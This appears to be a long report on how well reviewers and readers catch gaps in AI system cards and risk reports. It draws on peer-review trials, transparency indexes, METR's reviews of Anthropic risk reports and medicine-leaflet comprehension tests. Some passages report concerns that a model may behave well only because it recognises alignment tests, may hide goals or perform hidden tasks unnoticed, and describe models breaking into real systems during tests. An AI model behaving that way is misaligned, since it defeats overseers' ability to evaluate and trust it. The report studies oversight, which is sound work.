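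Experts misread charts too. Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars*, asked published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to move two averages on a chart until the difference between them was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 respondents were far off, and many didn't distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars. Report writers should therefore state in the caption what the bars mean and whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

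Readers also need to know whether a higher or lower score is better. In the Opus 5 card's table of AI research tasks, higher is better in most rows, but the time series forecasting row measures error, so lower is better. Opus 5 has the highest number in that row, 5.68 against 4.51 for Mythos 5, which means it did worst and missed the threshold of 5.3. Anthropic marks the threshold with a "less than" sign and says in the text that Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5, but a "lower is better" label in the row itself would be harder to miss.

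### Is a number for a judged risk false precision?

Nobody has measured how often misaligned AI causes a catastrophe, so Anthropic's rating of that risk is a judgement based on tests, monitoring and argument, not a measurement like a test score. If the company wrote "0.4%", readers might assume that it had calculated the figure, and newspapers would print it without the explanation. On this view, a vague word is more honest than a number because the risk isn't known precisely.

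This is a good argument against giving a single number, but a weaker one against giving a range. A developer could write: "We estimate a 0.1% to 3% chance of this outcome in the next 12 months. The lower figure assumes our monitoring catches nearly all serious incidents, and the upper figure assumes it misses half." (These figures are also invented.) A reviewer who has seen evidence that the monitoring misses more than half can then say that the upper figure is too small, whereas it would be much harder to show that a rating of "low" is wrong.

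Numbers also let a reviewer see how a developer combined its evidence. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company argues that severe, widespread misalignment it hasn't detected is "very unlikely". The list puts four supporting claims under this one, two that use the word "unlikely" and two that use "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they are independent. Suppose that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 35%, and that a reader begins with even odds. The combined probability is about 2% if the four pieces of evidence are fully independent, but about 20% if they all reflect the same underlying fact. A reviewer would want to know which case is closer to the truth, but can't tell from the words.

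Some evidence suggests that judged probabilities contain more information than words can convey. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analysed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories, like the ones intelligence agencies use, made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But those forecasters could learn from questions that were settled within months. AI developers get no such feedback on catastrophes, so their probability ranges for these events may be far too narrow, and reviewers should treat them as claims to check.

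Developers may also worry that a range will make them look unsure. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that numerical ranges reduced people's trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements reduced it more. The topics studied, such as unemployment figures, were much less frightening than an AI catastrophe.

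Vague words also make agreement less informative, because two organisations can both call a risk low when one means 0.1% and the other 5%. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. METR had been more critical of the February report, in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. If Anthropic had given a range, METR could also have said which part of it the evidence supported.

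## What reviewers miss and what helps them notice it

METR saw that Anthropic's evidence on automated research did not support its conclusion. Reviewers often miss this kind of fault, even in documents much shorter than a risk report. The best evidence of this comes from medical journals, where researchers have planted errors in papers, sent the papers to peer reviewers, and counted how many the reviewers reported.

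### Errors planted in journal papers

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper and received reports on it from 221 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. According to *The Peer Review Process*, the average reviewer commented on two of the eight, and nobody found more than five. Neither hiding who had written the paper nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed the number of weaknesses they found.

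Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test, reported in *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

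After the first paper, some reviewers attended a workshop, some worked through a self-teaching package, and the rest had no training. On the second paper, the trained reviewers found about three major errors and the untrained ones about two. By the third paper, six months later, this advantage had disappeared. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that other training and mentoring schemes have also had little impact, although 68% of reviewers in one survey thought formal training would help.

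These counts include only the errors that reviewers wrote down. Someone who finds a fatal flaw may recommend rejection without listing the rest, so the true figures could be higher. But in the trial by Schroter and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others. The error they mentioned most was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with under 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers who didn't recommend rejection had no obvious reason to leave out such a flaw, so most of them probably missed it.

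*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports another experiment, which is closer to the task of checking a safety claim. Researchers gave reviewers a fictitious paper whose results did not support its conclusions, and 68% of the reviewers didn't notice.

Missing information may be even harder to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of real trials. That study used a different method, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with the 30% for planted errors. I would still expect a lower figure for omissions, because they leave nothing on the page for a reader to react to.

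None of these reviewers were reading AI documents, so the percentages won't carry over exactly. A medical trial report has a familiar structure and is only a few pages long, so a reviewer of a 200-page system card has a harder job. On the other hand, journal reviewers are mostly unpaid volunteers with other jobs, while a regulator can assign several people to a document and send questions to the developer.

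### Checklists for reviewers

If reviewers overlook omissions, a list of what a document should contain seems an obvious remedy. Medicine has many such lists, called reporting guidelines. The one for randomised trials, for example, includes how patients were assigned to treatments. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a pilot trial whose organisers created ten errors per paper by breaking these guidelines. A reviewer who compared a paper with the right guideline, line by line, ought to catch many of the errors.

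Trials of checklists at real journals have been disappointing. Cobo, Selva-O'Callaghan and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, randomly varied whether editors at a Spanish medical journal suggested a checklist to reviewers and whether a statistician also reviewed the paper. Adding a statistician clearly improved the final papers, but suggesting a checklist had no detectable effect.

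Speich and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness in Published Articles*. In two randomised trials, journals reminded reviewers of ten important items, but the published articles were no more complete. The most favourable result is from a trial described in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, which suggested, but not conclusively, that an additional review based on reporting guidelines improved papers slightly.

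All of these trials judged the final paper. A reviewer might have pointed out a gap that the author then left unfilled, so the trials don't prove that checklists fail to help people notice things. They do show that sending busy reviewers a list achieves little. Making one person responsible for going through the list looks more promising, and an organisation reviewing a system card could do that easily. It could require an answer with a page number for every item, so that the reviewer has to look for each one.

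### Reading with a job to do

Software teams have tried a more demanding approach, called perspective-based reading, to inspect a program's requirements document before anyone writes the code. Each inspector takes the role of someone who will later depend on the document and has to produce something from it. A designer drafts a design, a tester writes test cases, and a user works out how to carry out a task. If the document doesn't specify the correct output, the tester can't write the test and so discovers the omission without having to look for it.

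*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) tested the method on professional developers at NASA. The developers inspected some documents in their usual way and others from an assigned perspective. Some of the documents described everyday systems and others came from NASA's field. Wherever the difference was statistically significant, the developers found more defects with perspective-based reading. But the method helped more with the everyday documents than with NASA's, perhaps because the developers went back to their usual way of reading on familiar material. If so, it may help experienced reviewers of system cards less than newcomers.

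Later studies disagree about how much the method adds and why. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (2001) compared it with checklists in three rounds at Bosch Telecom, with 60 professional developers inspecting code. Two-person teams found more defects with perspectives than with checklists, and with less effort per defect. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, had 30 students read requirements as users, designers or testers and found no significant difference in the defects each role detected. The benefit may therefore come more from having to do something with the document than from each person finding different defects.

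A reviewer of an AI document could try to write instructions for repeating one of its tests. For Model M's 100 expert questions, the instructions would have to say which version to load and which tools to switch on. Page 61 gives neither, so the reviewer would have to look elsewhere in the document. That search should lead them to page 139, even if they had never thought to ask whether the developer had tested the released version. Nobody appears to have tested this method on system cards.

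### Boyd's study of datasheets

The closest experiment on AI documentation tested datasheets for training data, which answer standard questions about a dataset, such as who collected it, how, and what it should not be used for. In *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset she had chosen for its ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a machine learning problem. Eleven of them also had a datasheet.

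The engineers with a datasheet opened it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. Engineers in both groups could recognise problems in the data, so the datasheet seems mainly to have prompted them to think about such problems sooner.

The groups in Boyd's study were small, and thinking aloud for a researcher may make people more careful than they would be at work. Boyd also gave the engineers an honest datasheet about a flawed dataset, whereas the document that reviewers of safety claims read may itself be incomplete. Her study supports asking developers direct questions about risks, but it doesn't show that readers would notice if a developer left one unanswered.

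### Several reviewers and their shared blind spots

The simplest way to catch more errors is to add reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of finding a given error, roughly the rate in the *BMJ* trials. If three reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 66%. With nine independent reviewers, it is about 96%.

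Real reviewers do worse than this because they tend to miss the same things. Some errors are obvious to almost anyone with the right training, while others require knowledge that none of the reviewers has. Suppose a document contains equal numbers of easy and hard errors, and each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each easy one and a 5% chance of finding each hard one. The average is still 30%, but a group of reviewers will, on average, find fewer errors than if the chance were 30% for every error.

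| Reviewers | Errors found if all are equally hard | Easy errors found | Hard errors found | Errors found overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 91% | 14% | 53% |
| 9 | 96% | over 99% | 37% | 68% |

By the ninth reviewer, the group has found nearly all the easy errors but missed most of the hard ones. A tenth reviewer with the same background would add very little. Someone with different knowledge would add much more, because some of the hard errors would be easy for them to spot. This may be why the statistician at the Spanish journal was so useful. For a chapter on biological weapons, a virologist and someone who builds AI tests would probably make a better pair than two virologists.

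Reviewers should also write down their findings before they talk to each other. Otherwise, someone who has spotted a problem may drop it when the others seem satisfied, and the group loses the benefit of having read the document separately.

### How transparency indexes score documents

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company disclosed how much computing power it used to train its model. Two researchers separately searched public information and scored each indicator for each company. They agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores and settled the other 148 by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores before publication.

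The first Foundation Model Transparency Index scored AI developers on transparency, and the average was 37 out of 100. In the next edition, in May 2024, the average for 14 developers was 58. But Bommasani and colleagues had asked the companies to submit the information themselves this time, and some disclosed facts they had not published before. So the higher average doesn't necessarily mean that model cards had improved.

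For the Summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected evidence on 33 indicators for seven companies from public sources and a questionnaire. Independent experts then gave each company a letter grade in each of six areas, with written reasons, and the Institute averaged the grades. Averaging suits questions without a yes-or-no answer, such as how adequate a company's plan is, but it can hide disagreement. An average of C can mean that every expert gave the company a C, or that half gave it an A and the other half an F. A reviewer needs the individual grades and reasons to tell which.

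The two scorers in the Transparency Index agreed 85.2% of the time, but they would have agreed on many items by luck. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa. Take two scorers who agree on 80% of items, each of whom says "yes" 70% of the time. If they answered at random at those rates, they would both say "yes" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of items and both say "no" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance alone would therefore produce 58% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

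(0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.52 is moderate. The Transparency Index reported 0.67.

Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when nearly every answer is the same. If both scorers say "yes" to 95% of items but never pick the same items for their "no" answers, they agree 90% of the time, but their kappa is slightly below zero. This can happen with system cards because almost every developer will include certain sections, such as intended use, and two scorers can agree on all those easy items while disagreeing about every important gap.

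High agreement doesn't make the scores correct, either. Two scorers who search the same pages with the same definition will overlook the same disclosure. Three AI scorers with similar training, like those in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, may also make similar mistakes. Neither index can establish whether a company's disclosures are true, which takes an outside reviewer with more access.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

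METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and they are among the best public records of what expert reviewers notice in a safety document. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic released together with METR's review and an internal one.

Rating a report's clarity and reasoning separately can help reviewers notice weak reasoning behind clearly presented evidence. In the spring 2026 reviews, METR gave each major claim separate ratings for whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) rated 15 claims from the Opus 4.6 report. It found no significant problem with the clarity of any of them, but it found significant issues with the reasoning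 behind eight. METR agreed fully with nine claims, mostly with five, and was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR had two main objections. Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in the alignment tests because it recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had not analysed this in depth. Anthropic also had little evidence of how much the model could do on its own, and relied mainly on a small staff survey. METR still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

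METR also noticed that Anthropic had left out an assumption. The part of the argument about Claude possibly sabotaging research at other AI companies would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude at scale with poorer safeguards. METR therefore wanted Anthropic to list among the report's assumptions that no other major developer was doing this.

Reviewers found out about other problems only in private. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and learned of methodological problems with a test of whether the model could carry out a hidden task unnoticed. The model probably performed worse on that test than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the report's other experiments.

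### A survey answer that went missing

The review of Anthropic's February 2026 argument on automated research helps show what a reader could have caught alone. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

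The table shows some of the problems that METR found, along with what a reader would have needed to notice them.

| Problem | What a reader needed | METR's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic ruled out full automation, but a large speed-up without it could also be dangerous | The risk report | Disputed the argument |
| Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields without arguing for this | The risk report | Asked for an explicit argument |
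| Five people had first given other answers, and Anthropic had followed up with them | The system card as well | Warned that follow-ups can push answers towards lower risk |
| One of those five never directly answered the question | Private correspondence | Said "none of the participants" was inaccurate |
| The lowest answer available was "less than 50%" | The survey form | Proposed an option below 1% |
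| The survey asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" | The survey form | Asked for neutral wording |

The answer options weakened Anthropic's case the most. All 16 people could have chosen the lowest option while believing that the chance was 40%, which is not very low. Anthropic shared the form privately, so someone with only the risk report was unlikely to discover this. Anthropic could have printed the question and its possible answers beside the result in a few lines.

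METR published two versions of this review, one of the original report and one that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In the updated version, METR removed its complaint about the missing answer because it expected Anthropic to make clear that one person had not answered directly. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest", which was in the survey but not in the report. The larger disputes about the reasoning remained. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only the report's evidence, but that evidence from elsewhere had persuaded it. The headline "METR agrees with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit this distinction, which is the most useful finding.

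METR began its review on March 6 and didn't publish it until May 8. By then Anthropic had issued a card for Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it let METR publish without redactions. METR wants future agreements to give developers only the right to redact. As long as developers can veto publication, readers can't know whether a company has blocked an unfavourable review.

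### When the reviewer's evidence is secret

Giving reviewers more access doesn't always give the public more to check. METR saw extensive internal data for its November reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could not have reached such a specific disagreement from the published report.

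But readers can't follow most of the reasoning behind the accompanying estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

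METR dealt with this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they can see how much of it rests on evidence METR could not discuss. METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

Preparing for an outside review can also expose what a company has overlooked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched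 about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

### AI reading assistants

Reviewers facing hundreds of pages will naturally ask an AI model for help, and developers already use AI to review their own documents. The contents list of Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". There are fewer good studies of how this help affects human readers.

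*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) reports three experiments in which people read non-fiction texts of about 500 words with the help of an AI model. Two hours later, they had 60 seconds to answer six multiple-choice questions on each text from memory. In one experiment, 26 people asked the AI questions either in a separate chat window or in margin notes attached to a passage. They understood and remembered the texts about equally well with both and took about the same time, but 65% ranked the margin notes first.

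In the next experiment, the AI wrote three short summaries in the margin. The 30 participants either chose the passages themselves or pressed a button to let the AI choose. Choosing their own passages took more effort and lengthened the median reading time from 2.8 to 3.4 minutes, but most participants preferred it. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly between the two methods.

The most important result for reviewers is that the AI tended to pick passages near the beginning of the text, while people spread their choices more evenly. If an assistant did the same with a system card, it would direct reviewers to the executive summary, which contains the developer's own verdicts and is the part they are least likely to skip. Joshi and Vogel used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and newer models may choose better. A reviewer could check by asking an assistant for the ten most important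 passages and looking at the page numbers.

The last experiment compared six kinds of note, from summaries written entirely by AI to notes written without it. The amount of AI involvement had no measurable effect on comprehension. This is mildly reassuring, but the texts were easy, the groups were small and the questions tested memory. None of the questions tested whether participants could tell what the writer had left out.

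Joshi and Vogel also describe a less reassuring study by Kreijkes and colleagues. High school students who took notes, with or without a chatbot, did better on a test three days later than students who only asked the chatbot questions. The students still preferred just asking questions, which they found easier and more enjoyable.

Other researchers have tested AI models as reviewers. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) planted an error in each of 13 short computer science papers, and GPT-4 found seven of the errors. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son and colleagues (2025) used a harder test, made up of errors that had led to corrections or retractions of published papers. The best model found 21% of them, and most of the problems it reported were not among the known errors. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so current assistants probably find more.

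Models can miss omissions even when they have the original text to compare. For *AbsenceBench* (2025), Fu and colleagues gave models a text and a copy with pieces removed, and asked them to list what was missing. Leading models made many mistakes, but they did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. This is another reason for developers to write "not run" or "withheld" instead of leaving an item out, because the label helps software as well as people.

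A reviewer of a system card usually has no complete version to compare it with. If the developer skipped a test and never mentions it, an AI assistant has nothing to retrieve and the reviewer has nothing to ask about. Suppose the reviewer and the assistant each find 20% of the omissions. If their findings are independent, together they would find 36%. If the assistant notices only what the reviewer would have noticed anyway, they still find 20%, and the reviewer may feel more confident because the two reviews agree.

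The assistant is therefore most useful for searches that a person has thought of but doesn't have time to do. Reviewers can list the tests and conditions they expect before opening the assistant, then ask it for a page number or "not found" for each item. They should check the "not found" answers themselves. Using an assistant from a different developer would at least avoid having a model judge its own maker's claims. For Model M, the request might be "List every version of the model that took a test, with page numbers." A correct answer would include page 139, but an assistant asked only to summarise the card might well repeat the claim on page 3.

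## Testing whether readers understand a document

Before publishing Model M's card, the developer could have checked whether reviewers would miss the note on page 139. It could have given the card to people who do that kind of work and asked them whether the evidence supported the claim on page 3. In a comprehension test like this, readers use a document to answer questions whose correct answers the testers chose beforehand. Medicine regulators in Europe and the United States use such tests, and their procedures are a good starting point for testing AI documents.

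### Ratings and readability scores

Most studies of AI documents measure readers' opinions. In *RiskRAG* (2025), participants rated a new kind of risk report more highly than an ordinary model card on several questions, such as whether it covered a wide range of risks. The study did not test whether they could name the risks correctly. In *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), interviewees found some prototype AI labels "very consumer-friendly", but the ratings for robustness and accuracy confused several of them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) describes an experiment that added detailed cards to 42 models and measured the effect on weekly downloads. Downloads measure demand for a model, and people may want a model without having read its card.

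Usability questionnaires can miss misunderstandings, because a reader who quickly finds the wrong answer may still rate the document as easy to use. The impact card study by Bogucka and colleagues used a better measure, because participants had to write emails using what they had read, but the emails were not rated for accuracy.

Readability formulas score a text without testing it on readers. The widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade needed to read a text from its average sentence length and average number of syllables per word. "Model M does not reach the expert threshold" and "Model M does now reach the expert threshold" both score at about grade 4, though they mean opposite things. The FDA recommends writing medicine labels at a fourth- to fifth-grade level, but it still wants companies to test whether people understand them.

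A document that is easy to understand can make some mistakes more likely. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of how a simple program had predicted somebody's risk of disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements. The explanation confirmed or contradicted the first but gave no basis for judging the second, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer from the explanation".

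With the easiest format, a chart of how the prediction changed with two measurements, 85% of people judged the first statement correctly. With the hardest, a description of the model's structure, 50% did. On the second statement, no more than 39% were right with any format, not much better than guessing among three answers. People did significantly worse on it with the two easiest formats than with the best one, a list of changes that would alter the prediction. Those who wrongly thought they could judge the second statement were also more confident than those who saw that they couldn't.

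Most of these participants knew little about machine learning, so reviewers would probably do better. Still, the study shows why a test for reviewers needs at least one question that the document can't answer. Without such a question, readers who scored 85% on the stated facts would have looked well informed.

### How the EU tests medicine leaflets

EU law requires the leaflet in a medicine's box to reflect consultations with the patients who will use it. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one way to meet this requirement, called user testing. Companies may use other methods if they can justify them.

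1. The company decides which information matters most and writes 12 to 15 questions about it, with the expected answers. The questions have to cover any critical safety issues. They use different words from the leaflet, so that participants can't answer by matching phrases, and come in a different order.
2. It recruits people who can imagine needing the medicine, including some who find written information difficult. It excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists.
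3. It tries out the questions on three to six people.
4. An interviewer gives each participant a realistic copy of the leaflet and asks the questions aloud, for no more than 45 minutes. Participants find the information, put it into their own words where appropriate, and explain what they would do. The interviewer also notes where they get lost.
5. The company revises the leaflet and tests it on new people until a group of ten gives satisfactory results. It then tests the final version on ten more.
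6. The regulator receives the questions, the answers, the interviewer's notes and every version of the leaflet that the company tested.

A document passes if 90% of participants can find the information and 90% of those show that they understand it. Only 81% of all participants therefore have to do both (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The Commission puts this at 16 out of 20 people, or 80%.

For the leaflet to pass, at least 16 of the 20 people have to answer each question correctly, though they need not be the same 16 each time. This is stricter than averaging the scores across questions. Suppose 19 of the 20 answer each of 11 questions correctly, but only six can answer the twelfth, about when to stop taking the medicine. The average score is still about 90%, even though 14 people wouldn't know when to stop.

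The Commission also rules out easy questions written to ensure a pass. Companies that follow the official leaflet template still have to consult patients. HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency, kept the 16-out-of-20 rule in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

Years of testing haven't made all leaflets easy to read. According to FDAnews' *European Commission Calls on EMA to Clarify Package Leaflets, Product Summaries*, the Commission found that leaflets were often too complex, especially for older people and those with weak reading skills. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2017) planned to review the guideline and wanted to stop translators from losing plain wording that came from user testing. A test of fifteen questions can't cover a whole leaflet, and testing in one language doesn't guarantee the quality of the others.

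### What 16 out of 20 shows

Twenty people are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure comprehension precisely. The simple error margin used earlier for Model M's score works poorly with groups this small, so statisticians often use the Wilson interval instead. If p is the share who succeeded, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% range, its two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

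For 16 successes among 20 people, this gives (0.896 ± 0.200) ÷ 1.192, so the leaflet may work for about 58% to 92% of patients.

A bad leaflet can pass a single question by luck. If only 70% of patients would understand an instruction, the chance that at least 16 of 20 participants understand it is about 24%. Passing every question is much harder. If the results are independent, a leaflet with 12 questions and a true success rate of 81% on each will pass all 12 only about 1% of the time. With a true rate of 95% on each, it will pass all 12 about 97% of the time.

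A company can revise and retest a document until ten people do well, and those ten then count towards the final 20. The company wouldn't have moved on if they had done badly, so the combined result will tend to be a little too good, and the last ten are the fairer sample.

### How the US tests medicine labels

The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) is guidance for companies that sell nonprescription medicines. The FDA sometimes requires a label comprehension study, for example before a new drug is sold over the counter or when a company adds an important warning.

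The company first lists the messages consumers need to understand. For each main message, it sets a target in advance for the share of people who should understand it, based on the medical consequences of a mistake. It then tests versions of the label and the questions on small groups before the main study.

Almost anyone may take part in the main study, because almost anyone can buy the medicine. The sample has to include enough people with low literacy for their results to be analysed separately. Companies must measure literacy with a proper test, because years of schooling don't reliably indicate it.

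Participants can consult the label throughout. In many questions, they apply it to an invented person, such as a mother working out the dose for a child of 52 pounds. When a question has two possible answers, the interviewer also asks for a reason, because half the people who guess will be right. The FDA warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as one of several choices, since people who don't know the answer will pick it because it sounds responsible. The equivalent choice in a test for AI reviewers would be "more evidence is needed".

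The pass rule accounts for sample size by requiring the lower end of the 95% range to be above the target, so a result equal to the target fails. With a target of 80% and the Wilson formula, all 20 people in a group of 20 would have to answer correctly, compared with at least 88 in a group of 100.

The FDA cautions that these studies don't predict what people will do with a medicine at home. Likewise, a reviewer may understand that a test covered the wrong version of a model and still approve the card because the deadline has arrived.

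### What researchers have tried on AI documents

Google Research's *Evaluate with Readers* gives advice on testing Data Cards, Google's structured summaries of datasets. It judges a card by whether readers can reach "acceptable conclusions" about the dataset. It recommends giving intended readers realistic tasks, watching for important information that experts skip, and asking someone with little knowledge of data to think aloud while using the card. It also suggests a questionnaire on how demanding the task was. Writers have to decide for themselves which conclusions are acceptable and how many readers must reach them.

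Google Research warns that readers who trust a publisher because of its earlier datasets may not read a new card closely enough to notice what is different. This warning also applies to system cards.

*Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (Piorkowski, González and colleagues, 2020) lists nine qualities of good AI documentation: completeness, conciseness, relevance, supporting evidence, vocabulary, clarity, structure, presentation and ease of navigation. Thirty-five people who build models then rated sections of six FactSheets, IBM's version of a model card, on a four-point scale, producing 125 evaluations.

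Opinions often differed, and they differed widely on the design section of the FactSheet for a program that classifies the sentiment of text. In a second study, 19 model builders each wrote a section for a reader new to machine learning. Some had example FactSheets, some first answered questions about the reader's needs, and some had no help. Three experienced writers of such documents then rated the sections, and each pair of raters agreed on 69% to 76% of the ratings. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups.

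These ratings help a writer see which paragraph to fix. For instance, one expert noticed that a section was full of terms its intended reader wouldn't know. But completeness, which the model builders most often called useful, is hard to rate from the page alone. Someone who doesn't know that Model M's developer tested the wrong version could give page 61 full marks for completeness.

Later projects have also mostly relied on opinions. *BenchmarkCards* (2024) describes interviews with ten users about whether a standard summary of a benchmark was useful and understandable, plus a survey of the benchmarks' creators.

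The closest thing to a comprehension test is a study at the French bank BNP Paribas. In *VERA*, Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard that shows AI evaluation results to staff who approve new systems. Ten employees answered six factual questions about one model using the raw result files, then six similar questions using the dashboard. The researchers had set the correct answers beforehand.

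Participants got 27 of 60 answers right with the files and 42 with the dashboard. Most of the gain came from two kinds of question. With the dashboard, nine in ten participants could count the requirements the model had passed or failed, up from one in ten with the files, and eight could rank a requirement by weakness, up from three. But only three correctly counted the tests behind the results with the dashboard, compared with seven with the files, because the dashboard grouped the tests together.

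That last difference could be chance, but it matters because counting what a developer tested is the first step towards noticing what it didn't test. Participants rated the dashboard's usefulness at 4.36 out of 5, and nobody could have learned from that rating that the dashboard might have made one task harder.

The study has other limits, most of which Quériaux and colleagues point out. Everyone used the files first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. There were two sets of questions, and eight of the ten participants got the same set with the files, so a difference in difficulty between the sets may also explain part of it. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, although the bank built the dashboard for compliance and risk staff. The files totaled only 119 lines.

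No published study appears to have tested reviewers on a full system card. Five searches of the preprint site arXiv for studies that scored people's understanding of model cards, system cards, AI labels or fact sheets found none that used a full system card. The searches covered papers from 2022 onwards but did not include PubMed or the wider web, and developers may have run tests they never published.

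### A test for Model M's card

A test for a system card could combine parts of both medical procedures. Nobody has tried the version proposed below, so its numbers are starting points. It uses the separate safety framework and a card of about 200 pages, which is invented so that no participant already knows the answers.

The testers prepare two versions. In version A, the four passages about the expert threshold stay where they are. In version B, the definition of the threshold and the note about the earlier version appear beside the score on page 61. The versions are otherwise identical and contain the same facts, so only the layout can explain a difference in how well readers understand them. In the trials of drug facts boxes, layout was not the only possible explanation.

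| Level | Question | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | How many questions did the model answer correctly in the expert test? | 48 of 100 |
| Interpret | What does that number measure? Use your own words. | The share of questions the tested model got right. Wrong answers include the share of experts it beat and its chance of succeeding at the dangerous task. |
| Integrate | What is the lowest score that would have reached the expert threshold? | 50, because the framework defines the threshold as the experts' median |
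| Notice missing evidence | Do the documents establish the claim on page 3? Why, or why not? | No. The developer tested an earlier version, without tools, and gives no score for the released one. |
| State confidence | How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that your answer about the claim is right? | No fixed answer; the testers compare it with the share of readers who were right |

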